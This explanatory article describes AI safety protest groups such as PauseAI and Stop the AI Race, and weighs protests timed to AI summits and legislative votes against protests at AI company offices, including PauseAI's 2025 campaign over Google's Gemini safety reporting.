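# AI safety protests timed to international summits and legislative votes

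## The groups, the summits and the laws

AI safety protests are demonstrations by people who want companies or governments to slow, halt or regulate the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The groups behind them took shape from 2023 onwards, as governments began to meet at international summits on AI and legislatures in Europe and the United States worked on AI laws. Most of the groups ask for some form of pause, a halt to training more powerful frontier models until someone can show that they are safe. Organisers have timed some demonstrations to a decision point, a scheduled moment when officials negotiate, vote, sign or veto. They have held others outside the offices of AI companies, often on days when no official decision was scheduled.

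### Who protests, and for what

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. Its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. The name comes from a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) describes the institute as PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI now has national chapters in Germany, France, Nigeria, Kenya and Australia, among other countries. Its British chapter, PauseAI UK, organises marches in London.

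PauseAI wants a pause by treaty. It argues that no company or country will stop alone, because companies are racing one another and so are countries. Stopping together would take an international agreement, which governments reach by meeting and negotiating, so PauseAI concludes that "the only way to achieve a true pause is through a summit". It cites as precedents the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, and the Stockholm Convention of 2001 on long-lasting pollutants. This reasoning gives PauseAI an obvious motive to protest during summits.

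PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, who is based in Berkeley. Like PauseAI, it calls for an international treaty, but it expects to do most of its good without one, by moving the "Overton window" (the range of policies that people treat as politically respectable) so that milder safety measures become easier to pass. In 2026, PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership, citing a principle against attacking people's character. In the LessWrong discussion *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, some commenters welcomed the break and others found the stated principle absurd. Although the two organisations are separate, PauseAI's list of milestones includes a gathering in San Francisco in February 2024, so a count of protests credited to "PauseAI" may include American events.

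Stop the AI Race addresses company chiefs instead of governments. Stop The AI Race makes one demand, that every chief executive publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other lab does the same. The condition is there to meet a familiar reply, that a company which stops alone merely hands the lead to a rival. The group points out that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause. In March 2026 it called rallies outside the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The local news site behind SFist's *A Stop the AI Race Protest* (2026) remarked that the organisers had not been explicit about what they wanted to accomplish during a pause. For a further march in July, Trazzi, in *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, announced a coalition of 13 groups and a condition that also covered China. (Stop AI,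 despite the similar name, is a different group, known for direct action against OpenAI.)

The British group Pull the Plug focuses on harms it believes are already under way. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, the theft of copyright material and the spread of data centres, and calls for democratic oversight and regulation of AI. The group's supporters marched through central London on 5 December 2026 with giant puppets of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Murden, 2026) in the left-wing paper Socialist Worker.

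The newest of the groups, Irreplaceable, is American. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched it in August 2026, according to *Freeze AI Now* (2026), a report by San Francisco's public broadcaster, KQED. It wants federal legislation and a freeze on rapid AI development. On 20 October 2026 it led a walkout across 50 US cities and college campuses, and one of the rallies took place outside OpenAI's headquarters.

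These differences in demand complicate any comparison of dates. A group that wants a treaty can time its protests to summits, and one that wants an act of Congress can time them to hearings and votes. Company chiefs don't publish a schedule of their decisions, so a group that wants a pledge from them can protest on any date. PauseAI UK made both kinds of demand in 2026. In February it marched past company offices to demand that chief executives back a pause. In November it marched to Downing Street, the prime minister's residence, to demand a treaty, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a report in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS. If one kind of protest turns out to achieve more than another, the reason may be what the protesters asked for and whom they asked, and the date may matter little.

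### The summit series

The United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the summit's stated objective was to monitor frontier models, discuss their risks and benefits, and find areas for international cooperation. About 100 invited guests attended. Leaders of 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on the need for international cooperation over AI safety. Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models. The participants planned to meet every six months.

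South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, partly online and partly in Seoul. Officials called it a "mini summit", and the Korean hosts added "innovation" and "inclusivity" to safety as its themes. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish policies for handling the risks of their most powerful models. Ten countries and the European Union also declared that their safety institutes would cooperate as a network.

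That network held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, at the invitation of the US government. The meeting brought together technical bodies and was separate from the summit series. Its declared aim was to begin "advancing global collaboration and knowledge sharing on AI safety". China was not a member of the network. Britain's institute ran a conference in the same city on 21 and 22 November, where researchers and the companies that had signed the Seoul commitments discussed how to put safety frameworks into practice. The two meetings were announced only that September, and PauseAI wrote that the announcement had taken it by surprise.

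France held the third summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It had first planned the event for November 2024. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists as objectives wide access to safe and reliable AI, AI that does less harm to the environment, and effective and inclusive global governance. The programme had five themes, including public services, the future of work, and trust. Before the summit opened, PauseAI objected to the removal of the word "Safety" from its title.

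India hosted the next summit in New Delhi, planned for 16 to 20 February 2026 (Rediff, *Switzerland to Host 2027 Global AI Summit in Geneva*, 2026). The Indian government named it the AI Impact Summit and built the programme around "people, planet and progress", emphasising what AI could do for development. There, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced that Geneva would host the following summit. Swissinfo (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates would be the host after that, in 2028.

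The fifth summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives its theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government is planning preparatory events and consultations, open to civil society, in the months before.

The summits in this series do not make law. They usually produce a declaration, which diplomats negotiate, often for weeks, before the leaders arrive. A government that signs makes a political commitment, so it can expect criticism if it ignores the declaration, but no court will enforce it. The companies' promises at Seoul are also voluntary, and PauseAI complained at the time that companies had ignored earlier ones. A treaty, by contrast, binds states under international law once they consent to it, usually through ratification at home. None of the summits has set out to conclude a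 treaty, so protesters who demand one are asking delegates for something that is not on their agenda, and a more modest request would be to add it.

### How a bill becomes law

Legislatures make binding rules in stages. In most US states, a member introduces a bill in one of two chambers. The chamber's leaders send it to a committee, which holds a public hearing, may amend the text, and votes on whether to advance the bill. A bill that costs money usually goes to a finance committee too. The whole chamber then votes on the bill, which is called the floor vote. The other chamber repeats the process, and if it changes the text, the two must agree on a common version. The governor signs the bill, vetoes it or, in most states, lets it become law by taking no action for a set number of days. Legislators can override a veto, typically with two-thirds of each chamber.

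A vote-timed protest is a demonstration scheduled around a committee hearing, a floor vote, a signature or a veto. What protesters can win depends on the step. A committee that is still rewriting a bill can give them part of what they want, but once the bill reaches a governor, its text is fixed and a single official must approve or reject it. In 2025 PauseAI told its newsletter readers that SB 53, a California bill on AI safety, would probably soon go to Governor Gavin Newsom for approval.

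The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then each settle on a position. Parliament does this through committee amendments and a vote of the full house, and the Council through bargaining among national governments. Negotiators from both institutions then meet with the Commission behind closed doors, in talks known as a trilogue, to produce one text, which Parliament and the Council must formally approve. For the EU's AI Act, Parliament voted on its position in June 2023, the negotiators reached a deal that December, and Parliament held its final vote in March 2024. The Council approved the act on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened. Protesters outside Parliament in March 2024 would have had a clear date and a public vote, but the bargaining over the text had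 ended three months earlier.

Britain still has no specific law regulating AI as a technology, according to a House of Commons Library report of October 2026 cited by CiudadCCS. Campaigners in London have therefore had less legislation to time protests around than those in Brussels or Sacramento.

### Date and place

A summit-timed protest is a demonstration timed to coincide with an international AI summit, wherever it takes place. An office protest is a demonstration at the premises of an AI company, such as OpenAI, on any date. One event can be both, since the first term refers to timing and the second to location.

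The simplest approach is to protest at the event itself, as PauseAI did outside Bletchley Park during the first summit in November 2023. Protests can also be held beforehand. PauseAI held its protests for the Seoul summit on 13 May 2024, eight days before the opening, because it wanted to persuade ministers to attend and to start negotiations towards a pause.

Protests at company offices that were timed to official events are harder to document. The American part of the May 2024 protests would qualify if it took place outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, but PauseAI lists only the countries that took part, not the addresses. A date close to a summit is not enough to show that a protest was timed to it. On 28 February 2026, eight days after the planned close of the New Delhi summit, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. In its press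 release, PauseAI (2026) called on chief executives to support a pause, which they could have done at any time.

Protesters have also gone to a seat of government when no decision was due there. On 15 September 2026 PauseAI UK demonstrated outside Downing Street after a fortnight of news about AI agents that had hacked companies and about warnings of human extinction. Tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign in the preceding days, according to the London newspaper report *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). This was an unscheduled protest, meaning one prompted by news or rising concern rather than by an official calendar. The demonstration that PauseAI called for 23 February 2026 at the European Parliament in Brussels, just after the New Delhi summit, is harder to classify. Its location was a legislature, but it demanded that the EU open negotiations for a global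 treaty and did not concern a bill.

In June 2025 PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking the safety commitments Google had signed at the Seoul summit. The protest was not timed to a summit or vote, but it took place in the same month as PauseCon, PauseAI's first training event.

When a protest's date is considered separately from its place, evidence can in principle help answer whether tying it to an official date brings more influence, more visibility, or neither. A protest has influence if officials or companies act differently from how they would have acted without it. Any claim of success has to account for this counterfactual, which cannot be observed. Visibility means press coverage and turnout, which are easier to count. A summit gives reporters a news peg, a current event that justifies a related story, but it also gives them presidents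 and ministers to write about. A protest could gain attention without changing anything, or sway a few officials while hardly anyone else noticed.

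## The case for protesting when governments decide

PauseAI has made the fullest case for protesting around official decisions. Its case starts from a race that it thinks will keep companies and countries from stopping alone. According to the group's *Theory of Change*, companies race because the best model can command a far higher price, and countries race because the leader gains an economic and strategic advantage. PauseAI believes that people inside the labs tend to understand the risks but have strong incentives to press on.

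### From a race to a summit

PauseAI wants individual countries to act at once, especially the United States, where nearly all the leading companies are. But it doubts that a national pause would last long. A treaty changes a government's incentives, because the government knows that its rivals have promised to stop too.

Under the treaty that PauseAI (2024) formally proposed, an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would have to approve large training runs and the release of new models. Developers could train general-purpose systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, only if they could guarantee that those systems were safe. PauseAI wants every UN member state to sign, though it expects a small group of countries to start the process and others to join.

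PauseAI describes a summit as "often the event" where the kind of treaty it wants is "initiated and signed". The ministers who could open negotiations gather there on a known date, together with the foreign counterparts whose agreement they would need. DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024) reports that before the Seoul summit, PauseAI aimed to convince "the few powerful individuals (ministers)" attending that nobody else could fix the problem. On this argument, people at an AI company feel unable to stop alone, so it makes more sense to protest at a summit, where ministers could make everyone stop.

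The step from treaty to summit is the weakest in the argument. PauseAI itself describes a route to a pause that needs no treaty. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used to train AI, TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML. If any of the three stopped, PauseAI argues, the whole industry would have to pause, so campaigners could lobby those companies or the governments with leverage over them. Summits would matter little to that campaign, and this route is hard to reconcile with PauseAI's statement elsewhere that a summit is the only way.

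PauseAI's leaders have since put more emphasis on organising between summits. In June 2026 da Rui and Fournes argued in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that politicians who privately accept the danger do nothing because no organised group of voters demands action. They cite Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with PauseAI at its Brussels conference but asked for more public support. A pause would still need a government influential enough to convene the others, as Britain did at Bletchley Park, and those governments would need to see a domestic political benefit in joining. Da Rui and Fournes regard protests as signals of how large and serious the pro-pause public is. On that view, a summit is a good occasion to send the signal, but its strength depends mostly on the organising done beforehand.

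### What happened at Montreal and Stockholm

PauseAI's *Why we need AI Safety Summits* cites two treaties as evidence that its route works. One is the Montreal Protocol, which restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, drew on more than 35 interviews to argue that a network of atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials influenced both the timing and the strictness of the rules. In his account, the network mattered most because it swayed the US government and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, and other governments and firms then had to respond. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, also stressed the critical role that scientists can play.

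DuPont had commercial reasons to support international limits on CFCs. According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), its CFC business had become barely profitable, and forecasts put the price of substitutes at five to ten times that of the main CFCs. In 1986 the company's scientists concluded that growing production would damage the ozone layer, and DuPont endorsed international limits, which Maxwell and Briscoe call "the critical moment" in the controversy. DuPont preferred a treaty to a stricter American law, and its support depended on assurances that European competitors would gain no advantage.

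Public pressure had helped make the CFC business unprofitable. Environmentalists organised boycotts of spray cans after the 1974 findings, according to the *Supplemental History and Background Information Supporting the Joint NGO Statement* (2012). In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs as propellants. Other firms followed, and Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that this put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The boycotts put pressure on shops and manufacturers twelve years before the Montreal conference. Public interest then faded until 1985, when British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

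Greenpeace began its campaign against CFCs in 1986 and aimed many of its protests at producers. Activists once stuck labels reading "Environmental Devil" on the tanks of the German company Hoechst, according to a case study in the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners. Greenpeace derided the Montreal Protocol as too kind to the chemical industry. Craig, writing for the Environmental Defense Fund, notes that the head of the American delegation credited the treaty to science and the power of public opinion. But public opinion covers much more than protest, including what people bought and how much the ozone hole frightened them.

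The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that a treaty can restrain competitors who would not all stop by themselves. It fits the first step of PauseAI's argument less well, because one country did act alone. The United States restricted CFCs in aerosols in the 1970s, while European governments declined to follow, and Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost a fifth of the world market as a result. *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello, 2019) argues that the Reagan administration then used the protocol to impose on other countries a level of protection that American law already required. PauseAI would predict the loss of market share, but the sequence suggests that a national law can come first and give a government a motive to seek a treaty.

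The comparison with AI also fails because DuPont expected to profit from substitutes, whereas frontier AI companies have no obvious product to sell in place of the models they would stop building. Substitutes remained important after the 1987 agreement was signed. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, calls the agreement only a partial solution, which governments strengthened over the next eight years as companies found replacements for CFCs.

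The Stockholm Convention covers persistent organic pollutants, toxic chemicals that break down slowly and travel far from where people use them. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *A Brief Introduction to the Stockholm POPs Convention* (2005) traces the treaty to 1995, when the governing council of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) asked for an assessment of twelve such chemicals. In June 1996 an intergovernmental forum found enough evidence to justify a binding agreement, and in February 1997 the council ordered negotiations. Delegates met five times between June 1998 and December 2000, and settled their last disputes overnight in Johannesburg. When ministers and diplomats from 91 countries signed the treaty in Stockholm five months later, campaigners could have changed almost nothing in it.

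Campaigners were involved before the signing. IPEN, an international network of environmental and health groups, attended the negotiations from its founding in 1998. In its *Stockholm Declaration*, IPEN credits its members with important contributions to many of the treaty's provisions. This is IPEN's assessment of its own work, which consisted of taking part in the talks alongside industry representatives. The Stockholm case is therefore stronger evidence for sustained pressure on negotiators than for demonstrations, and weakest as evidence for turning up on the day of the signing.

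### What an official date might add

The treaty argument gives campaigners a reason to address ministers, but not a reason to do so in the week of a summit, since they could write to the same ministers at any time. Timing a protest to a summit might help in three ways, which need separate tests because one could work while the others fail.

Timing a protest to a summit or vote may give reporters a reason to cover it. In its guide to organising protests, PauseAI tells members to choose a relevant place and adds that a relevant date is "even better". Gordon (2024) began a TIME story about the protests of 13 May 2024, *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, by noting that the Seoul summit was a week away. The London protest Gordon described had about 20 people, and an editor might have ignored one that small without the summit. But as DailyAI pointed out, OpenAI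 released GPT-4o on the same day, so reporters had a second reason to write about AI. PauseAI also attributes its coverage to the newness of the subject, which it says attracts journalists even to small protests. That novelty would help on any date, though it would wear off.

If tying a protest to a summit helps it attract press coverage, summit protests should receive more coverage than office protests of similar size held around the same time, and the reports should mention the summit. Equal coverage of the office protests would be evidence against this, as would heavy coverage of the summit that left out the protesters.

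A common date may also let small groups in many cities act together. A protest of twenty people in London is easy to dismiss, but Gordon counted protests in thirteen countries that day. For the Paris summit, PauseAI's *Next International Protest* listed 18 cities in 16 countries, including Kinshasa, Melbourne and three cities in Norway, though organisers in Zürich and Milan had yet to announce the details. Da Rui and Fournes think simultaneous pressure weakens the familiar excuse that "we" cannot stop because "they" never will. They report that twelve national groups joined a campaign around the 2026 summit in India and that supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries.

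Organisers can coordinate protests on any day. PauseAI's next coordinated campaign was about jobs, and its French chapter held simultaneous demonstrations in several cities as part of it. A summit adds little to coordination unless it brings out groups that would not otherwise have acted together. If it does, more cities should take part around summits than on dates organisers choose themselves, and governments in different countries should receive the same request at the same time.

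The third possible benefit is that campaigners can tie their demands to a named decision and ask an official for something specific. They can ask a minister to attend a summit, propose an agenda item or refuse to sign a declaration, then check whether it happened. PauseAI's guide for local groups gives an American example that doesn't require a summit, in which 50 calls and 50 letters from constituents are used to persuade one representative and two senators to back a treaty publicly. Legislatures suit this approach well because a floor vote has a text, a date and usually a record of how each member voted.

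PauseAI's requests at summits have been less precise. One exception was its call for ministers to attend the Seoul meeting, which some were not planning to do. That request was small enough to grant and easy to verify. But in a draft of its page for the protests, PauseAI (2024) asked policymakers to prevent companies from building a superintelligence, companies to support a pause in principle, and summit guests to put safety ahead of economic growth. PauseAI (2023) had made the same requests, almost word for word, for its protest at Bletchley Park. None of these requests depended on what delegates would decide in Seoul.

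PauseAI's demands for the Paris summit in February 2025 were closer to a programme for the meeting. It asked organisers and delegates to make safety the focus, work on treaties against serious and existential risks, plan international bodies that could enforce those treaties, and compare national practices. But it did not ask a particular minister to propose a specific item. It also planned the protests for 7 to 11 February, and the summit opened on the 10th. By then the organisers had already drawn up the agenda that PauseAI was asking them to change.

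PauseAI NYC's *Summit of the Future Demonstration* called on people to gather at the UN headquarters in September 2024 to support the Global Digital Compact, an agreement with proposals on AI governance that member states were about to adopt. The request was clear, but governments expected to adopt the compact anyway, so its adoption would be weak evidence of the protest's influence.

If asking for a specific decision helps protesters, officials who receive such a request should take the requested action more often than comparable officials who don't. Ministers who had planned to skip the Seoul summit should have been more likely to go if they faced a protest at home. Specific requests should also succeed more often than general ones. The idea would look doubtful if delegates behaved the same way whether or not anyone had protested in their country.

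### Could a summit have agreed a pause?

One objection is that the AI summits were never going to negotiate a pause, as the organisers had made fairly plain. Before Bletchley Park, Matt Clifford, the British prime minister's representative for the summit, called a pause "premature" and said he did not expect "hard controls" to come out of the meeting. PauseAI quoted him on its protest page. The day before the Seoul summit, Bello (2024), of the Future of Life Institute, expected leaders to sign a declaration and ministers to adopt a statement. Before the Paris summit, PauseAI wrote that the meeting looked increasingly unlikely to produce the regulation the group wanted. It described Anne Bouverot, who was leading the French preparations, as dismissive of warnings about AI.

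The Montreal conference differed from an AI summit because governments had negotiated beforehand and sent plenipotentiaries, delegates with authority to conclude a treaty. UNEP's *Conference of Plenipotentiaries on the Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons to the Vienna Convention* (1987) lists Australia's participants, including its High Commissioner to Canada, a diplomat from Geneva and an official from the chemicals and wastes branch of a government department. Heads of government at an AI summit have more power than these officials did, but they arrive without a draft treaty to sign.

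PauseAI can reply that getting an issue onto the agenda comes first. It suggests that its early protests helped bring about the Bletchley summit. Even while demanding an immediate pause, it called the summit a chance to take the "first steps" towards international regulation. Its volunteers ask politicians both to put AI risks on the agenda and to draft a treaty. The precedents of the Montreal Protocol and the Stockholm Convention support this reply. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* traces the protocol back to the Vienna Convention of 1985, which gave countries a framework for negotiating rules on ozone-depleting substances. Binding limits followed two years later. The Stockholm Convention took six years from the first request for an assessment to the signing.

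In both cases, though, UNEP carried the work from one meeting to the next. Each AI summit has a new host with its own programme, so an item that one host accepts can disappear under the next, as the word "Safety" did from the title in Paris. A sympathetic phrase in one declaration is therefore not enough to support the agenda-first argument. If the argument is right, a treaty, or at least the risks that might justify one, will take up more of the official programme over successive summits, partly because of the governments that protesters pressed.

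## The case for protesting at company offices

AI companies decide year-round when to train frontier models, how to test them and when to release them. Protesters go to company offices to reach the people who make these decisions. Valerie Sizemore, a leader of the direct-action group Stop AI, told Fortune (2026) that the group remains focused on protesting at lab headquarters in San Francisco.

A company can also delay a release, publish a safety report or let outsiders test a model without a treaty or a foreign government's consent, so protesters can ask for something it could deliver within weeks. Ministers at a summit can promise very little unless the other delegations agree.

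Offices are also easier to reach. They are open most of the year, while a summit lasts a few days and admits invited guests. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in September 2025. Days later Michaël Trazzi, who went on to organise Stop the AI Race, began another outside Google DeepMind in London. A fellow striker, Denys Sheremet, joked to Dazed that getting there was "a bit quicker than going to San Francisco". The strikers needed no invitation and did not have to wait for an official event, though protesting outside an office does not guarantee a meeting with the people who run the company.

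A single company also makes a simpler news story than a declaration signed by dozens of governments, because it has one chief executive and one press office that reporters can ask for a reply.

### Employees as an audience

Protesters outside an office can speak to the people who build the models. Reichstadter addressed his appeal to Anthropic's "management, directors, and employees". Protesters hope that some employees will press managers to change course and that others will resign. AI companies compete for a small pool of skilled researchers, so they might take the loss of a few seriously.

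Trazzi wrote in *The hunger strike to stop the AI race* that his protest "received internal support from employees at DeepMind". This is his own account, and sympathy from employees does not amount to a change in company policy.

There is better evidence that employees can influence a company once they organise. Google's staff protested against its work on Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) credits them with halting the contracts. But those employees organised from the inside, so their success doesn't show that protesters outside an office can persuade employees to organise.

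In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee doubts that even staff have much power over the company. Google had already ignored a large petition on the issue that concerned the writer, who expected sit-ins, strikes and mass resignations to fail too. The writer thought Google would not care if 100 research engineers left, but might listen if about ten people it could hardly replace threatened to go. Protesters would then need to persuade particular researchers, who may not be the ones who stop to talk. Resignations could also backfire, because managers will face less opposition if the employees most worried about safety leave first.

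### The 2025 campaign against Google DeepMind

PauseAI's campaign against Google DeepMind began with a complaint about the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the Seoul summit, Google had signed commitments that included explaining whether governments took part in testing its models. On 25 March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a safety report. A Google executive called the release "experimental" in early April. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the safety report was missing. According to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, Google would not tell the magazine whether the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, had been involved. Google published a short report on 16 April. Twelve days later, it added more detailed results and a mention of unnamed outside testers.

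PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June. It demanded that Google treat any publicly accessible model as "deployed", publish a timetable for future safety reports, and state for each release which agencies and outside groups had tested the model and when (PauseAI, *The Google DeepMind Protest*, 2025). PauseAI still wanted an eventual moratorium, but Google could meet these demands by itself. Ella Hughes, who organised the protest, said the company needed "a big reminder that people are paying attention", according to Islington Tribune's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*. PauseAI's event page lists 128 attendees, while Shu (2025), in *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI (AI Protest Actions #1)*, put attendance at about 60.

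On 29 August PauseAI UK repeated the three demands in an open letter to Demis Hassabis. Its volunteers had emailed their MPs to ask them to sign. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63 signatories from both houses of Parliament and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, including Lord Browne, a former defence secretary.

TIME received the letter before publication and questioned Google. The company now said it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI, but only after releasing it to the public. It also named three other testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google denied breaking its commitments. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told the magazine that other companies' apparent violations worried him too, and that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind was nearby.

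When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it wrote in the launch announcement, Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, that it had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI". Miller (2026), in *One Year of PauseAI UK*, found it notable that Google gave the institute this early access "a couple of months after" the letter.

### Did the campaign change Google's behaviour?

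The campaign's strongest claim to credit is for Google's answer to TIME. Reporters had asked about AISI in April and got no answer. Google answered when TIME was about to publish a complaint from 60 politicians. The June protest had not been enough to get that answer, although it may have helped PauseAI recruit signatories. Nobody outside Google can say how much the politicians mattered and how much the magazine did.

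The campaign is harder to credit with the early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Miller mentions the two events together but does not say that one caused the other, and Google had given the institute such access before. The Verge's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, citing the Financial Times, reported in early 2024 that the institute could use unreleased models, including Gemini Ultra. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, wrote that Google DeepMind had worked with the institute on testing since November 2023. They announced a broader research agreement in the same week that Google DeepMind (2025) announced plans for an automated laboratory in Britain. Google therefore had other reasons to cooperate with the British government. It may have lapsed with Gemini 2.5 Pro and returned to its normal practice with Gemini 3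 Pro, in which case the campaign could have hastened the return or made no difference.

Google also published the safety report for Gemini 3 Pro on time. A commenter on the newsletter thezvi noted that the safety results came out with the model this time, instead of a month later. But the improvement may be partly due to how Google labeled its models. It published its first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro the day it moved that model from "experimental" to "preview", and it launched Gemini 3 Pro as a preview from the start.

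PauseAI got only part of what it asked for. The launch announcement named several testers but included no timetable for future reports and no new definition of deployment. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) summarised what outside evaluators had found about chemical and biological risks without naming the evaluators.

Comparing Google with companies that PauseAI had not singled out would help show whether the campaign caused Google's behaviour. TIME noted that xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4 and OpenAI had published one for its Deep Research tool 22 days late. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, added that Meta's report on Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's. If these companies had also become more open by the end of 2025, a shift across the industry would explain Google's behaviour at least as well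 as the campaign does. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a parliamentarian asked the government in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access as Google. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on the models being tested.

The campaign depended on the commitments Google had signed at the Seoul summit. They allowed PauseAI to point to the company's own promise instead of having to persuade politicians that its conduct was dangerous. PauseAI also argued that holding Google to account would "maintain the legitimacy of the international AI Safety Summits" and make regulation easier to pass. The letter gave PauseAI UK contacts in Parliament, and Miller reports that several signatories later spoke in a debate on AI safety that the group helped to organise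 in December 2025.

### Studies of protest against companies

One campaign can't show whether protest usually affects companies. In a 2007 study, the sociologists Brayden King and Sarah Soule looked for an effect on share prices across 342 protests against publicly traded American companies that the New York Times had reported between 1962 and 1990. They used each company's earlier performance to estimate how its shares should have moved with the market, then compared that estimate with the actual returns from 20 trading days before the protest to five days after it.

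Share prices did an average of about 1 per cent worse than expected. The average shortfall was 0.4 per cent for the 274 protests that did not coincide with other news about the company, such as earnings figures or layoffs. King told BYU, his university at the time, that the losses amounted to "millions of dollars".

Stock returns fell more when a protest received more press coverage, but the number of protesters made no statistically detectable difference. Each additional paragraph in the New York Times was associated with a further drop of about 0.1 percentage points. After controlling for other features of the protest and the company, King and Soule found that returns were about 4 points lower for protests about labour issues and about 5.6 points lower for protests about consumer issues. Companies that had received heavy coverage over the previous year saw smaller drops, perhaps because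 investors already knew their faults.

These results are only mildly encouraging for AI safety groups. The protests that worried investors were about labour or consumer issues. The risk of human extinction is neither, though a protest about AI and jobs might come closer. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is constantly in the news, which should weaken the effect. The sample also left out protests that the newspaper did not cover, so the average probably overstates the effect of protests in general. King and Soule measured how investors reacted, not whether companies gave way, and they did not compare protests at offices with protests elsewhere.

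Protest may also work by disrupting a company's operations. King (2011) summarises a long line of research in which disruption forces organisations to pay attention and sometimes to concede. Boycotts and blockades can cause that kind of disruption, but sixty people outside an office for a day disrupt very little. A small, orderly protest has to work through reporters, employees or politicians instead, as PauseAI's did.

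Pi and colleagues studied 43 cases in which people challenged an organisation's use of AI. The companies and public bodies denied responsibility, played down the harm, avoided scrutiny, or delayed and made strategic concessions. Challengers often won only partial or reversible changes. The researchers picked well-documented cases for their variety, so the findings don't show how often challenges succeed. Google fit this pattern in 2025, when it denied any breach but released some of the information critics wanted.

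### The cost of pausing alone

A company gives up little by publishing a safety report, but by pausing it could lose customers, investors and researchers to a rival that kept going. Evidence that protesters can win some disclosure is therefore weak evidence that they can win a pause.

Stop the AI Race tries to remove that drawback by demanding a conditional promise. The writer Robin Sloan joined the group's July 2026 march from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's because of the "elegance" of that demand, and would have stayed away from a general protest against AI (Sloan, 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). At the March rallies, Trazzi told a reporter that once everyone had agreed, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI" (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*).

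An executive can easily make such a promise, though, because it requires nothing until the others have made it too. After that, somebody has to check that they all keep it. For the London march of February 2026, PauseAI's *March Against the Machines* proposed independent auditors and an international treaty. PauseAI also counted Hassabis's statement of support for a pause as its first win, writing "one down, two to go". Hassabis made the statement to a reporter two years after PauseAI first called for a pause in principle. As with Gemini 3 Pro, the order of events does not show that the campaign was the cause.

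Many people who protest at offices also want governments to act. Miller told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for "real regulation". According to Shu, Stop AI used the slogan "Close OpenAI!" for a July 2025 demonstration and demanded that the US government shut the company down. After Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for government intervention, Trazzi announced a march from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to San Francisco's City Hall. He invited the companies' employees to join in asking the mayor and the board of supervisors to enforce a pause in the city.

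## The case for acting before the date or when public alarm rises

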